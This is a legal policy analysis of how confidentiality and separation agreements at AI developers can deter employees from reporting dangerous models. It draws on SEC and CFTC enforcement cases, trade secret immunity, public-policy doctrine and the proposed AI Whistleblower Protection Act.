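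A drafter can avoid the problem with two sentences such as "I give up damages, back pay and other personal relief from the Company for the claims released above. I do not give up any award that a government programme pays for information." The False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the US government, makes the second sentence necessary. The Department of Justice explains that the act lets a private person sue on behalf of the United States and receive part of the recovery. That person earns the award by suing the company, so a broad promise not to sue could appear to rule it out.

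### Awards for reports about AI

Whistleblowers who report AI dangers currently seem to receive no award. No AI safety institute is known to pay for information, and neither is the EU AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. California's and New York's laws on advanced AI do not appear to create awards either. Freshfields describes the EU's whistleblower system as built on reporting channels and protection from retaliation, without financial incentives. Britain's tax authority pays some informants, but those payments don't cover a report to the UK AI Security Institute about a pathogen.

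An award waiver can still cost an AI researcher a lot of money, because a case about a dangerous model may also involve an offence that carries an award. If her company told investors that the model had passed a test it failed, she could seek an SEC award. If the company sold the model to a federal agency and falsely certified the same result, the False Claims Act might apply. Some former Acadia employees sued under that Act over healthcare billing and received 19 per cent of almost $20 million, roughly $3.8 million, according to the National Law Review's *Former Acadia Employees Received Reward for Blowing the Whistle on Healthcare Fraud* (2024). They sued in 2017, two years before the earliest agreement for which the SEC penalised Acadia.

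Commodities law is a less obvious source of awards, but a developer could break it with a trading system that places and cancels orders to move a futures price. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) also pays 10 to 30 per cent when sanctions exceed $1 million. The National Law Review (2026) describes a rule, effective from 16 October 2026, that presumes the full 30 per cent when the CFTC collects up to about $16.66 million, which would be an award of about $5 million at the upper limit. The presumption applies only if the whistleblower was not at fault, did not delay unreasonably and did not interfere with the company's internal reporting systems. A $50 million case exceeds the limit, so the award could be anywhere from $5 million to $15 million, as at the SEC.

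The SEC protects only its own awards. The Los Angeles Times (2016) noted that the Health Net order did not address whistleblower lawsuits outside securities law, and the statement Health Net had to send former employees mentioned only SEC awards. An AI developer could therefore exempt only SEC awards from a waiver without violating Rule 21F-17(a), though other agencies or the courts might object.

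It is less clear whether an award waiver also discourages reports that would earn nothing anyway. A researcher who fears a pandemic is probably not thinking about a percentage of sanctions, and a clause like Foot Locker's at least makes clear that she may go to the authorities. The waiver might even make her more credible, because nobody could accuse her of wanting the money.

A single test result may support both a danger report and a claim for an SEC award. Whistleblower lawyers often work for a share of the award, so a researcher who believes she has waived it may not look for a lawyer, or may have to pay one by the hour. She would then have less help with the danger report too, including with working out whether her carve-out covers it. She could also lose her job over either report, and without an award she would have less to live on.

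The SEC's orders identify no one who stayed silent because of a waiver, so they can't be used to estimate how often that happens. The effect is probably small when the facts suggest only a danger and larger when they also suggest fraud. It could grow if Congress or a state starts to pay for reports of dangerous models, because a waiver as broad as Foot Locker's would, on its face, cover those awards too.

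## Permissions that are too vague, too narrow or contradicted elsewhere

Foot Locker's former employees at least knew they could report to the SEC, even if they would earn nothing for it. Other agreements leave workers unsure whether they may report at all. The permission may be too vague for anyone but a lawyer to apply, it may be so narrow that it rarely applies, or another document may take it away.

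### Savings language

Specimen C lets a worker disclose confidential information "only as permitted by law". This is close to circular, because the law generally lets people pass on information unless something forbids it, and here the contract forbids it. On a broad reading, the phrase allows every disclosure that no statute prohibits. A court would probably reject that reading because it would leave very little of the confidentiality clause. The remaining, narrow reading allows only disclosures that a statute protects.

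None of the orders discussed here penalised a company for using the exact phrase "as permitted by law" as a carve-out. The SEC has penalised companies whose agreements contained similar phrases, including Health Net, but the penalties were for the agreements' award waivers. In another of these cases, Acadia Healthcare assured employees that they did not "waive any right that cannot be waived under law" (quoted in Willkie's *Recent Expansion of SEC Whistleblower Protection Rule Enforcement*, 2024). So savings language does not prevent a penalty for a bad clause, but it is less certain that the SEC would penalise savings language on its own.

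The closest case is the June 2024 action by the CFTC, the commodities regulator, against the commodity trader Trafigura. It was the first enforcement of CFTC Regulation 165.19, which forbids impeding communication with the agency's staff about possible violations of commodities law. Arnold & Porter's *CFTC Ramps Up Whistleblower Protections* (2024) quotes the regulation, whose wording closely follows the SEC's rule. According to the CFTC, Trafigura's employment and separation agreements from 2017 to 2020 made no exception for regulators or law enforcement, and this impeded people from talking voluntarily to investigators. Trafigura paid $55 million, but BCLP's *CFTC's Consent Order with Trafigura Trading* (2024) lists three violations, including trading on misappropriated information, so it is hard to infer how much of the total was for the contracts.

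Two of the CFTC's commissioners objected to the charge. Pham (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Caroline D. Pham Regarding Settlement Order with Trafigura Trading*, said she had repeatedly asked to see the offending agreements and had received one job offer letter and one separation agreement. The offer letter required employees to get written approval before disclosing confidential information, but it had two savings clauses that voided any wording that might violate a law or regulation. The separation agreement required the employee to cooperate with government investigations. Mersinger, in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Settlement With Trafigura Trading*, complained that the agency had given itself the power to "line-item edit" companies' agreements.

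If Pham described the offer letter correctly, two savings clauses did not protect Trafigura. But she also complained that the order left out important details of the wording, so drafters can't learn from it why the clauses failed. They probably failed because such clauses help mainly in court. A judge can strike out the approval requirement afterwards, but an employee reading the letter sees that she needs written approval and can't tell that this requirement is void.

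The US National Labor Relations Board, which protects workers' right to organise and discuss their working conditions, had already reached much the same conclusion. In *Ingram Book* (1994), it held that a handbook disclaimer saying the law would prevail over any conflicting policy did not save an unlawful rule, because ordinary employees can't be expected to analyse company rules as lawyers do. In *First Transit* (2014), it accepted that an express notice of employees' rights can sometimes clarify an ambiguous rule, which favours specific wording over a general disclaimer. These decisions concern a different right, and the statute the Board enforces excludes most supervisors. The Board's test for workplace rules has also changed several times with its membership. But its reasoning about how employees read rules applies equally to Specimen C.

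The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency, also wants the permission in writing. It won't approve a settlement between a worker and an employer over a retaliation complaint unless the settlement allows future reports to government officials, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026). OSHA's manual includes a template with an explicit carve-out.

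### Disclosure only when the law requires it

An exception for disclosures "required by law" is narrower than one for disclosures "permitted by law", and the SEC has penalised companies for using the narrower wording. Few laws oblige employees to report their employer, so the exception mainly covers subpoenas and court orders. It usually doesn't cover a safety researcher who reports a concern without having received either. The SEC also pays awards only to people who volunteer information, so the narrower wording excludes the people its whistleblower programme is for.

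According to the SEC's *In the Matter of D. E. Shaw & Co, L.P* (2023), D. E. Shaw, a New York investment firm with more than 750 employees, barred new employees from disclosing confidential information without its authorisation "except as may be required by any applicable law" or by order of a court or government body. The firm used this exception from August 2011, when Rule 21F-17 took effect, until April 2019. Confidential information included anything employees learned at work that could reasonably be expected to harm the firm if third parties found out, which would include evidence of fraud.

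D. E. Shaw gave some departing employees an even stricter version. It sent exit letters to investment staff in its quantitative businesses, reminding them not to disclose confidential information to third parties without the company's written authorisation, but left out the exception for disclosures required by law. An employee who relied on the letter without checking her original contract would have thought she had fewer rights than she did.

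The SEC applied the same reasoning to consultants in two of its seven settlements of 9 September 2024, with the software company AppFolio and the credit-reporting agency TransUnion. According to Davis Polk, these were the first cases in which the SEC had brought charges over a consulting agreement. AppFolio had signed 68 such agreements between January 2020 and October 2023. The SEC quotes a typical one, which allowed disclosure "as may be required by applicable law or regulation" or under a valid court order. Consultants at both companies also had to notify the company before they disclosed anything, according to A&O Shearman's *SEC Reaches Three Separate Resolutions In Continued Focus On Whistleblowers* (2024).

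Both companies had also used award waivers, but the consulting agreements may explain most of AppFolio's penalty. FX News Group's *SEC fines seven cos more than $3M in total* gives that penalty as $692,250. At $9,750 per agreement, the apparent rate for the other penalties that day, this would cover 71 agreements, of which 68 could be the consulting agreements. An AI developer that hires outside specialists to test a model should therefore check their contracts as carefully as its employees' contracts, because a consultant who finds that a model helps with a pathogen has the same reason to report it as an employee does.

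### Permission to answer an agency but not to approach it

Some carve-outs let a person speak to an agency only after it asks her a question. This is broader than an exception for subpoenas, because she can also answer questions in an informal phone call. But an agency can only ask about things it already knows or suspects.

From March 2020 to July 2023, J.P. Morgan Securities typically asked clients who received a credit or settlement of more than $1,000 to sign a release, and at least 362 did, according to the SEC (2024). The release required them to keep all information about their account confidential. Its carve-out let them respond to "any inquiry about this settlement or its underlying facts" from the SEC, other government bodies or FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, and disclose information "as required by law". The SEC found a violation because clients could not report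 anything on their own initiative.

J.P. Morgan had itself reported some of these disputes to FINRA, as FINRA's rules required. The SEC replied that this did not mitigate the restriction on clients. That seems right, since the report gave the firm's account of what had happened, and the client's might have differed. After SEC staff objected, J.P. Morgan revised the release and wrote to clients that they could communicate voluntarily with any governmental or regulatory authority.

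The penalty was $18 million, which GAO describes as the highest the SEC had imposed for impeding reports. That is almost $50,000 per release, while the clients had received between about $1,000 and $165,000 each. D. E. Shaw paid $10 million. Both firms were registered with the SEC, which AI developers normally aren't, and the SEC didn't explain in its orders how it arrived at either figure. The amounts are therefore a poor guide to what a developer would pay or which defect the SEC considers most serious.

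Permission to answer questions would help the safety researcher very little, because an AI safety institute that has never heard of the pathogen test has no reason to ask about it. She could suggest that the institute ask about biological evaluations, but the suggestion might itself disclose confidential information.

### A statement that no report has been made

A carve-out that allows all future reports can still fail to protect a worker who has already made one. According to the SEC (2023), from 2011 to 2022 the real-estate company CBRE gave separation pay only to employees who signed a statement that they had not filed a complaint against it with any federal agency. Bisnow's *CBRE Hit With $375K Penalty For Violating SEC's Whistleblower Protection Rule* reports that 884 employees signed in the last two years of that period.

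After 2015, CBRE added a carve-out that looks good in isolation. It provided that nothing in the agreement prohibited filing a charge with four named agencies, including the SEC, or taking part in their investigations (quoted in the National Law Review's *SEC Brings Enforcement Actions to Remedy Improper Contractual Limitations on Whistleblower Activities*, 2023). The SEC found that the carve-out was "prospective in application" (order quoted in Cooley PubCo, 2023) and did not cure the problem.

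The statement CBRE required was a claim of fact, and a carve-out that lifts a prohibition can't make a false claim true. That holds even if "nothing in this agreement" covered past complaints as well as future ones, as CBRE could have argued. An employee who had already written to the SEC had to either lie or refuse to sign, like departing staff at Two Sigma, and she would lose her separation pay if she refused. CBRE employees could not sign before their last day, so the statement covered their whole time at the company.

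Employees had more to lose at D. E. Shaw, where about 400 departing employees had to state that they had filed no complaint with any government agency. Some of them stood to receive millions of dollars in deferred pay. One form of termination agreement required an employee who failed to sign, or later revoked her signature, to return any deferred pay already received and cover the firm's legal costs of recovering it.

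An employer can also ask a worker to sign a statement about what they know. On 24 September 2024, the SEC penalised a Florida investment adviser whose severance agreement with one employee included one. The employee had complained internally and threatened to go to the SEC. The agreement preserved his right to an SEC award but required him to declare that he had not reported to the SEC and knew of no facts that would support a report. If he reported later, the firm could use the signed declaration to attack his credibility. A&O Shearman do not name the adviser, but the terms match those of GQG, whose notice clauses the SEC also penalised.

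An AI developer might want a departing safety researcher to make a similar statement, that she knows of no undisclosed safety problem. The company has a legitimate reason to ask, because she may know of a fault that her managers have missed. But it can ask in an exit interview and doesn't need to make her severance depend on a signed declaration. It should also make clear that she need not reveal any report she has made to an authority.

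### A sound carve-out contradicted by another document

On 15 March 2017, after a series of SEC cases against other companies, D. E. Shaw emailed all its employees about their right to report possible violations of law. The firm said they could talk to regulators and give them documents without notifying it, and that none of its agreements or policies prohibited this. It also put similar wording into its code of ethics and its reporting policy, which employees had to acknowledge every year.

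The email did not change the contracts. The firm kept using the restrictive employment agreement for another two years and the old release until June 2023, when the SEC was already investigating. The email also did not prevent a finding that the firm had violated the rule.

A departing employee could reasonably assume that the release overrides the email, even though the email expressly covered every agreement and a court would probably have held D. E. Shaw to it. She signs the release last, perhaps years after she read the email, and a large payment depends on it. The release is also the more formal document. Many contracts contain an "entire agreement" clause, which cancels earlier promises on the same subject, and an employee who found one might conclude that the email no longer counted.

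The Florida adviser made the opposite mistake, putting restrictive wording in the first document and good wording in the later ones. Twelve job candidates signed an agreement that forbade them to tell anyone, expressly including government agencies, that they had received confidential information. Those the firm hired then signed a second agreement with a proper carve-out, and the compliance manual also contained one. Rejected candidates presumably never saw the better wording. The SEC found that the conflicting documents created confusion and impeded reports. The adviser paid a $500,000 penalty that covered both these agreements and the severance agreement.

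An employee of an AI developer may have signed an offer letter, a confidentiality agreement and the terms of a share grant before seeing a separation agreement. A sentence giving the carve-out priority over all other documents helps, but D. E. Shaw's email had much the same effect and the firm was still penalized. The company also has to correct each template and write to people who signed the old ones.

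### Evidence that unclear terms deter reports

A worker bound by Specimen C has to know the law before she can know what her contract allows. Even after paying for legal advice, she may bear the risk of being wrong, while the benefit of a warning goes mostly to other people, so it would be rational for her to do nothing.

The GAO's report supports this account, though its evidence is thin. GAO interviewed officials from four federal agencies and specialists from six organisations with experience of whistleblowing, including Whistleblower Aid, the Government Accountability Project and the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. It chose the organisations by judgement and referral, and it did not survey workers. Most of the specialists thought that restrictive or unclear agreements discourage reports when they do not specify permitted channels, even if no court would enforce them, because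 employees may not know this. Two also mentioned the cost of legal advice. The organisations know the subject well, but some of them exist to help whistleblowers, and none can count the people who never contacted anyone, so the report does not estimate how often unclear wording stops people from reporting.

According to the D. E. Shaw order, the confidentiality terms in the employment agreement and the release at first discouraged one former employee from talking to SEC staff. In most of these cases the SEC knows of nobody who was discouraged this way, but that is weak evidence that the wording was harmless, because the agency would seldom hear from someone who never came forward.

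Researchers have studied the effect of unenforceable terms more directly in other contracts. *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (Prescott and Starr, 2024) reports a large survey of American workers about non-compete clauses, which restrict an employee from joining a rival. Workers tended to think their clause was enforceable even when it was not. In an experiment within the survey, telling some of them what the law was changed their beliefs and stated plans, but an unenforceable clause still seemed to influence their decision about a new job. *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (Furth-Matzkin, 2019) reports experiments with residential leases, in which tenants were much more likely to bear a cost the law placed on the landlord if the lease wrongly assigned it to them.

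The tendency to treat a written term as binding without checking is the finding most likely to carry over to confidentiality agreements. The non-compete experiment also suggests that explaining the law doesn't fully undo the effect of a bad term, which is a good reason for an employer to rewrite the contract and not just send an email like D. E. Shaw's.

The size of the effect may be different at AI developers. A worker who reports her employer may lose her job, so a doubtful clause could deter her more than a void non-compete deters someone with a better job to go to. On the other hand, a researcher who believes that a model could help cause a pandemic has a much stronger motive than a tenant arguing over a repair bill, and she can probably afford a lawyer. The law is also less settled for her, because a tenant can look up who pays for a repair, but no website explains what "as permitted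 by law" allows a researcher to send to an AI safety institute. Neither study measured reports to an authority, so any figure for AI developers would be a guess.

### A general rule followed by named examples

Specific wording can also cause problems. Lists of authorities go out of date. For example, the British and American AI safety institutes both changed their names in 2025. Courts may also infer that the parties meant to exclude anything not listed. Pham made a related complaint about Trafigura, saying that companies around the world would have to revise huge numbers of documents because those documents lacked the "magic words" Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

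These objections are fair when a carve-out only lists agencies, and adding a few general words at the end doesn't fully answer them. CBRE's carve-out named four agencies and then added "or a comparable federal, state, or local agency". A lawyer for the company could argue that an AI safety institute is not comparable to the Department of Justice or the SEC, because it evaluates models and doesn't prosecute anyone.

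A carve-out should begin with a general rule that covers any government agency. D. E. Shaw's 2019 employment agreement allowed employees to give confidential information, including documents, to "any regulator or any other national, federal, state, or local governmental agencies or commissions". It named no specific agency, and the SEC described this wording in its order without objecting to it. The SEC objected instead that the firm had left its release unchanged. J.P. Morgan's corrected release also refers to any governmental or regulatory authority. The SEC therefore does not seem to require particular wording, at least when the general rule is this broad.

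A general rule alone can still leave a nervous reader wondering whether a particular body counts, and this is where examples help. A developer could write:

"I may give information, including documents, to any government body without telling the Company. Government bodies include the SEC, the CFTC, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. These examples do not limit this permission, which prevails over every other Company document."

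If a government renames one of these bodies or creates a new one, the first sentence still covers it. The company can keep a current list of contacts on its internal website. An omission there does no harm because the contract doesn't depend on the list.

Some developers will find "any government body" too broad, since it would let an employee send model weights to a hostile foreign intelligence service. They could limit the rule to countries where the company operates or offers its models, and require an approved secure method for sending the most dangerous files. They will probably also want to add D. E. Shaw's limit, which let employees report only "possible violations of law or regulation". That limit could exclude the researcher's report, because the researcher knows of no law that releasing the model would break.

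## Whether a carve-out covers dangers that are not illegal

A carve-out that lets an employee write to any government body can still be too narrow if it limits what she may write about. D. E. Shaw's carve-out covers only "possible violations of law or regulation", a limit that looks harmless because people tend to think of whistleblowers as exposing crimes. In a June 2024 open letter, quoted in Bullock and Arnold's *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025), current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected to the same limit in whistleblower statutes. They wrote that these laws "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated".

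### One test result under three triggers

Suppose the safety researcher's agreement lets her report to any government body, so that only the subject of her report matters. As before, the model gives serious help with a biological weapon, and no rule forbids its release.

A carve-out for possible securities violations, like Specimen A, doesn't cover the result unless she also has some reason to think the company misled investors or broke another securities rule.

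A carve-out for violations of any law would also let her report deceived customers or a false statement to a federal agency. But it still requires her to suspect that someone broke a law, and she doesn't. Bullock and Arnold discuss a similar case, in which a model can plan devastating cyberattacks. They think a prosecutor might win a conviction after a disaster because some American criminal laws are very broad. A good lawyer could perhaps find a possible violation in the researcher's case too, but she would then depend on the lawyer's ingenuity.

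A carve-out for danger reports covers her result directly. The differences between the three become clearer if the company's conduct changes:

| What the company does | Possible securities violation | Violation of any law | Danger to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the model and makes no claims about the test | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Tells investors that the model passed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
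| Tells a federal customer that the model passed | Only if it also misled investors | Yes | Yes |
| Overstates its revenue to investors | Yes | Yes | No |

The revenue example is there because a carve-out for dangers alone would not cover ordinary fraud. A developer should keep the usual wording about violations and add dangers to it.

An employer might reasonably worry that "danger" is a matter of opinion, and that a disgruntled employee could use it as an excuse to hand over trade secrets. Lawmakers have dealt with this worry before. Bullock and Arnold point out that federal law already protects railway workers who report hazardous conditions, and federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. The risk of abuse is also smaller when the carve-out allows reports only to government bodies, which don't compete with the company.

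### When a safety concern becomes a securities matter

The main American rule against securities fraud, the SEC's Rule 10b-5, forbids false statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. It also forbids half-truths, which mislead by leaving something out. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. To prove a violation, the SEC must also show that the company knew the statement was misleading or, in most courts, was reckless about it.

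So the researcher has a securities matter if her company raises money by telling investors that none of its models gives meaningful help with biological weapons. Her test contradicts the claim, and investors would probably care, since the truth could bring lawsuits or a government ban. Bullock and Arnold call the illegality of the company's behaviour in their cyberattack example "highly uncertain", even though the company also misrepresents its safety tests in public. If that company was selling shares at the time, though, the misrepresentation may well be the easiest part of the case to prosecute.

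The SEC has already settled charges against two investment advisers for "AI washing", which means exaggerating how much a company uses AI (The Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). Those cases show little about how the SEC would treat a false claim about safety, but it would rely on the same basic prohibition.

This route doesn't work if the company says nothing about the danger. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a pure omission does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. A company that never mentions biological tests has therefore not told a half-truth about them. Vague statements such as "we take safety seriously" usually don't violate the rule either, because courts assume that investors ignore them.

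Even a strong securities case might not deal with the danger, because securities law is meant to give investors the truth. The company could correct its statement, warn investors that the model helps with pathogens, and release the model anyway.

### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls Anthropic the first publicly traded frontier AI company, although Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, also build advanced models and have been listed for years. OpenAI has not listed its shares, but The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that it may do so as early as 2027.

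Rule 21F-17(a) applies whether or not a company is publicly listed, as the SEC's case against the privately held Monolith shows. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* gives violations by publicly traded or SEC-registered companies as examples of when AI employees can seek protection under the Dodd-Frank Act. Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation also covers private employers such as OpenAI, but it protects only people who have reported to the SEC.

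A listed company must tell investors much more, including describing its material risks in its prospectus and annual reports, so it has less room to stay silent about a dangerous model. According to The Paypers, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight. General warnings like these make it harder to argue that a company misled investors. But the federal appeals court that covers California has held, in cases against Alphabet and Facebook, that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. If a developer warned that its models "might" help with weapons after a test had shown that one did, the researcher could have a good case.

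Listed companies must also have disclosure controls, and the SEC charged Activision over controls that failed to collect employees' complaints about workplace misconduct. The SEC could try the same argument against a listed AI developer that ignores safety complaints. The argument would be weak if the complaint concerned a single test, and somewhat more plausible if managers kept the people who write the company's reports from seeing a whole series of complaints.

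Another statute, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, protects employees of listed companies from retaliation. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that it may cover AI workers who report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules. Unlike Dodd-Frank, it also covers reports to a supervisor. An Anthropic researcher who tells her manager that the company is misleading shareholders about a test can therefore rely on the Act, which generally won't help her counterpart at OpenAI. The Act probably won't help her if she says only that the model is dangerous.

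### Trade secret immunity

Many American confidentiality agreements contain a paragraph about immunity for disclosing trade secrets, which an employee could easily mistake for a general carve-out. The immunity, created by the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)), protects an individual from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade secret law if she meets several conditions.

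She must disclose the secret in confidence, so a post on social media doesn't qualify. She may disclose it only to an attorney or, directly or indirectly, to a federal, state or local government official. She must also act "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". A separate provision covers secrets in court filings if she files them under seal, so that the public can't read them.

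If the researcher sends her test log to CAISI, she meets the condition about the recipient, because CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce and its staff are federal officials. She does not meet the condition about purpose, because she suspects no violation of law. If she did suspect securities fraud but mainly wanted to stop the release, the company could argue that she did not act "solely" to report the fraud.

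The carve-out doesn't cover giving the log to the UK AI Security Institute, even if she suspects that her company has broken a law, because British civil servants are not "Federal, State, or local" officials. Neither are the European Commission's staff. She may give the log to her own lawyer to get advice about a suspected violation, but that doesn't make it safe for the lawyer to pass it on to the Institute.

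She might also have to prove her purpose in a lawsuit. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. He claimed the immunity, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because the court could not yet tell why he had taken the documents or what he planned to do with them.

The immunity has another gap, which matters even when she reports a crime. It covers liability under trade secret law, but a claim that she broke her confidentiality agreement falls under contract law. A court might decide that Congress can't have meant to allow that claim, since it would make the immunity nearly useless, but the text doesn't settle the point. Some of what she wants to send may also not be a trade secret. A bare test score, for example, might have no commercial value to a rival, and then only the contract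 would forbid her to disclose it.

Employers must give notice of the immunity in any agreement on trade secrets or other confidential information that they made or updated with an employee, contractor or consultant after the act became law on 11 May 2016. They may instead refer to a policy document that explains how to report suspected violations. A worker who gets no notice still has the immunity, and the employer can't recover exemplary damages or legal fees from her in a federal trade secret lawsuit, though it can still sue her for ordinary damages.

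### When courts refuse to enforce a confidentiality clause

If no statute or carve-out protects the researcher, she can argue that enforcing the clause would be against public policy. American courts have long refused to enforce some contracts on this ground. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, a court weighs the interest in enforcing a term against the public policy that enforcement would harm, and refuses to enforce the term only if the policy "clearly" outweighs that interest. The court considers how strong the policy is, judging by statutes and earlier decisions, and how much refusing to enforce the term would serve it.

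The argument works best when the contract would hide a crime or obstruct an agency. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972), a surveying company promised to keep its results confidential, then discovered that its client's oil well slanted under a neighbour's land and told the neighbour. The client sued for breach of contract and lost. In *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996), a federal appeals court upheld an order stopping a drug company from enforcing settlement terms that barred employees from helping the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission investigate sexual harassment.

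In both cases, the court could point to a law that someone had probably broken. The researcher can't point to one, though her lawyer could cite the federal ban on biological weapons as evidence of a strong public policy. The company would answer that Congress banned the weapons but chose not to ban releasing models that might help someone make them. A judge who had read the test log might well side with the researcher, especially if she had sent it only to a government institute, but doing so would mean extending these cases.

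How much the researcher takes also matters. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), an employee who suspected fraud against the government copied almost eleven gigabytes of company files. The appeals court that covers California saw "some merit" in a public-policy exception for whistleblowers but did not decide whether to adopt one. It held that the employee had broken her agreement either way, because she had taken files indiscriminately. The researcher is in a much better position if she sends one test log and a short explanation than if she copies her team's whole folder.

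All this is of limited use to someone deciding whether to report. A court will rule on the clause only after she has disclosed the information and the company has sued her, perhaps years later, and judges in different states may disagree. Bullock and Arnold think a company might lose such a lawsuit, but that the threat of one could still discourage people. If the company instead takes back shares or withholds severance pay, she would have to be the one to sue to recover the money.

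### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators proposed a more reliable protection in May 2025. Their bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792), would forbid retaliation against current and former employees and independent contractors who report an "AI violation" or a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. The companion bill in the House, H.R.3460 (2025), has the same title.

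An AI violation can be a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The worker doesn't have to be right as long as her belief is reasonable. She may report to a regulatory or law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, Congress, or someone at her company with the authority to act. If the company retaliates, she can complain to the Department of Labor and, if it hasn't decided within 180 days, go to court. She could get her job back and receive twice her lost pay.

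The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely, imminent and serious the harm was. It decided that the chief of the US Park Police had disclosed such a danger when she told a newspaper that a lack of officers had led to more accidents on a busy road. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that courts have not required a catastrophe, whereas California's law on advanced AI sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

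The researcher's result should qualify. A biological attack would be extremely serious, and the model could become available within weeks. The likelihood of an attack is the weakest point, since it depends on a stranger who wants to carry one out, but the test at least shows that the model would help. A general fear that some future model might escape human control would probably not be specific enough. Bullock and Arnold accept this limit "for better or worse", as part of a balance with the company's interest in protecting its secrets.

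The words "failure to appropriately respond" are harder to defend. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to remove the words. They argue that the worker would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, that nobody knows what an "appropriate" response is, and that an employer could cite any cosmetic measure as a defence. This somewhat overstates her burden, because she needs only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. But the condition would still cause trouble in the common situation where she tells her manager about a danger as soon as she discovers it, because the company hasn't yet failed to respond. Read literally, the bill would not protect that first internal warning, which is the one companies should most want to receive.

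A developer could leave the condition out of its own carve-out without waiting for Congress: "I may also report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, whether or not anyone has broken a law." Luskin wants the bill to go further and cover a company's failure to follow its own safety procedures. An employee could judge such a failure more easily than a danger, because she could compare what the company did with its written procedures.

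The bill would not cover some evaluators. Gitau and colleagues point out that a researcher at an independent testing organisation is neither an employee nor a contractor of the developer whose model she tests. If she made the same discovery about the pathogen, the bill would not stop the developer from cutting off her access to its models.

### Whether the bill would remove the clause

Under the bill, no contract may waive or alter "the rights and remedies provided for in this section". Bullock and Arnold write that this "clearly resolves the NDA [non-disclosure agreement] issue". Gitau and colleagues also conclude that an employer could not enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who had made a protected report. They are probably right, but the bill doesn't expressly declare such agreements void. Its central right is freedom from retaliation, so a court would have to accept that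 suing a worker over a protected report is a form of retaliation. The company might reply that the bill protects only a "lawful act" and that breaking a contract isn't lawful. A court would probably reject this argument, because accepting it would let employers contract out of the bill, but an explicit provision could avoid the expense of litigating the point.

The more important criticism, from Sayidali and colleagues, is that the bill does nothing for a researcher who is still deciding whether to report. She may not know that her agreement is unenforceable, and the company can still legally ask new employees to sign it. They want an equivalent of Rule 21F-17, under which the SEC can penalise a company for an agreement's wording alone. Gitau and colleagues propose a ban on imposing or maintaining any agreement that "could reasonably be understood to prohibit or restrict" a protected report.

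Bullock and Arnold wrote a year before this criticism, but their article suggests two replies. The first is that a clear federal statute would itself reassure people, because employees and their lawyers could point to it. That would help, though in the survey experiment on non-compete clauses, telling workers what the law was did not fully undo the effect of an unenforceable term. The second is that a ban on wording would force companies to revise their agreements, which might lose the bill some political support. Bullock and Arnold praise the bill because it imposes no affirmative obligations on companies, and they suggest that this light burden may explain why even some libertarian-minded commentators have welcomed AI whistleblower bills.

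A ban would also need someone to enforce it. The SEC can open a case about a template on its own initiative, while the bill relies on complaints from individuals who have suffered retaliation, and people who stayed silent usually haven't. Gitau and colleagues separately propose letting the Secretary of Labor fine organisations up to 1 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue. Their draft applies the fine to breaches of the bill's subsection on retaliation, so Congress would also have to put the ban on wording in that subsection. With the ban and the fine in place, the Department of Labor could do for reports of danger roughly what the SEC does for reports of securities violations.

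### Where the federal bills stand

The Legal 500 reported on 5 November 2026 that the bill was still pending in Congress and that Senator Chuck Grassley, its main sponsor, had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. Congress was still negotiating the bill at the start of December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and it is unclear whether the final text will include the amendment.

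The third proposal began as a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft had a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the two representatives split most of the draft into 11 bills and moved the safety rules to another, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. It is unclear whether the whistleblower section was kept. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte.

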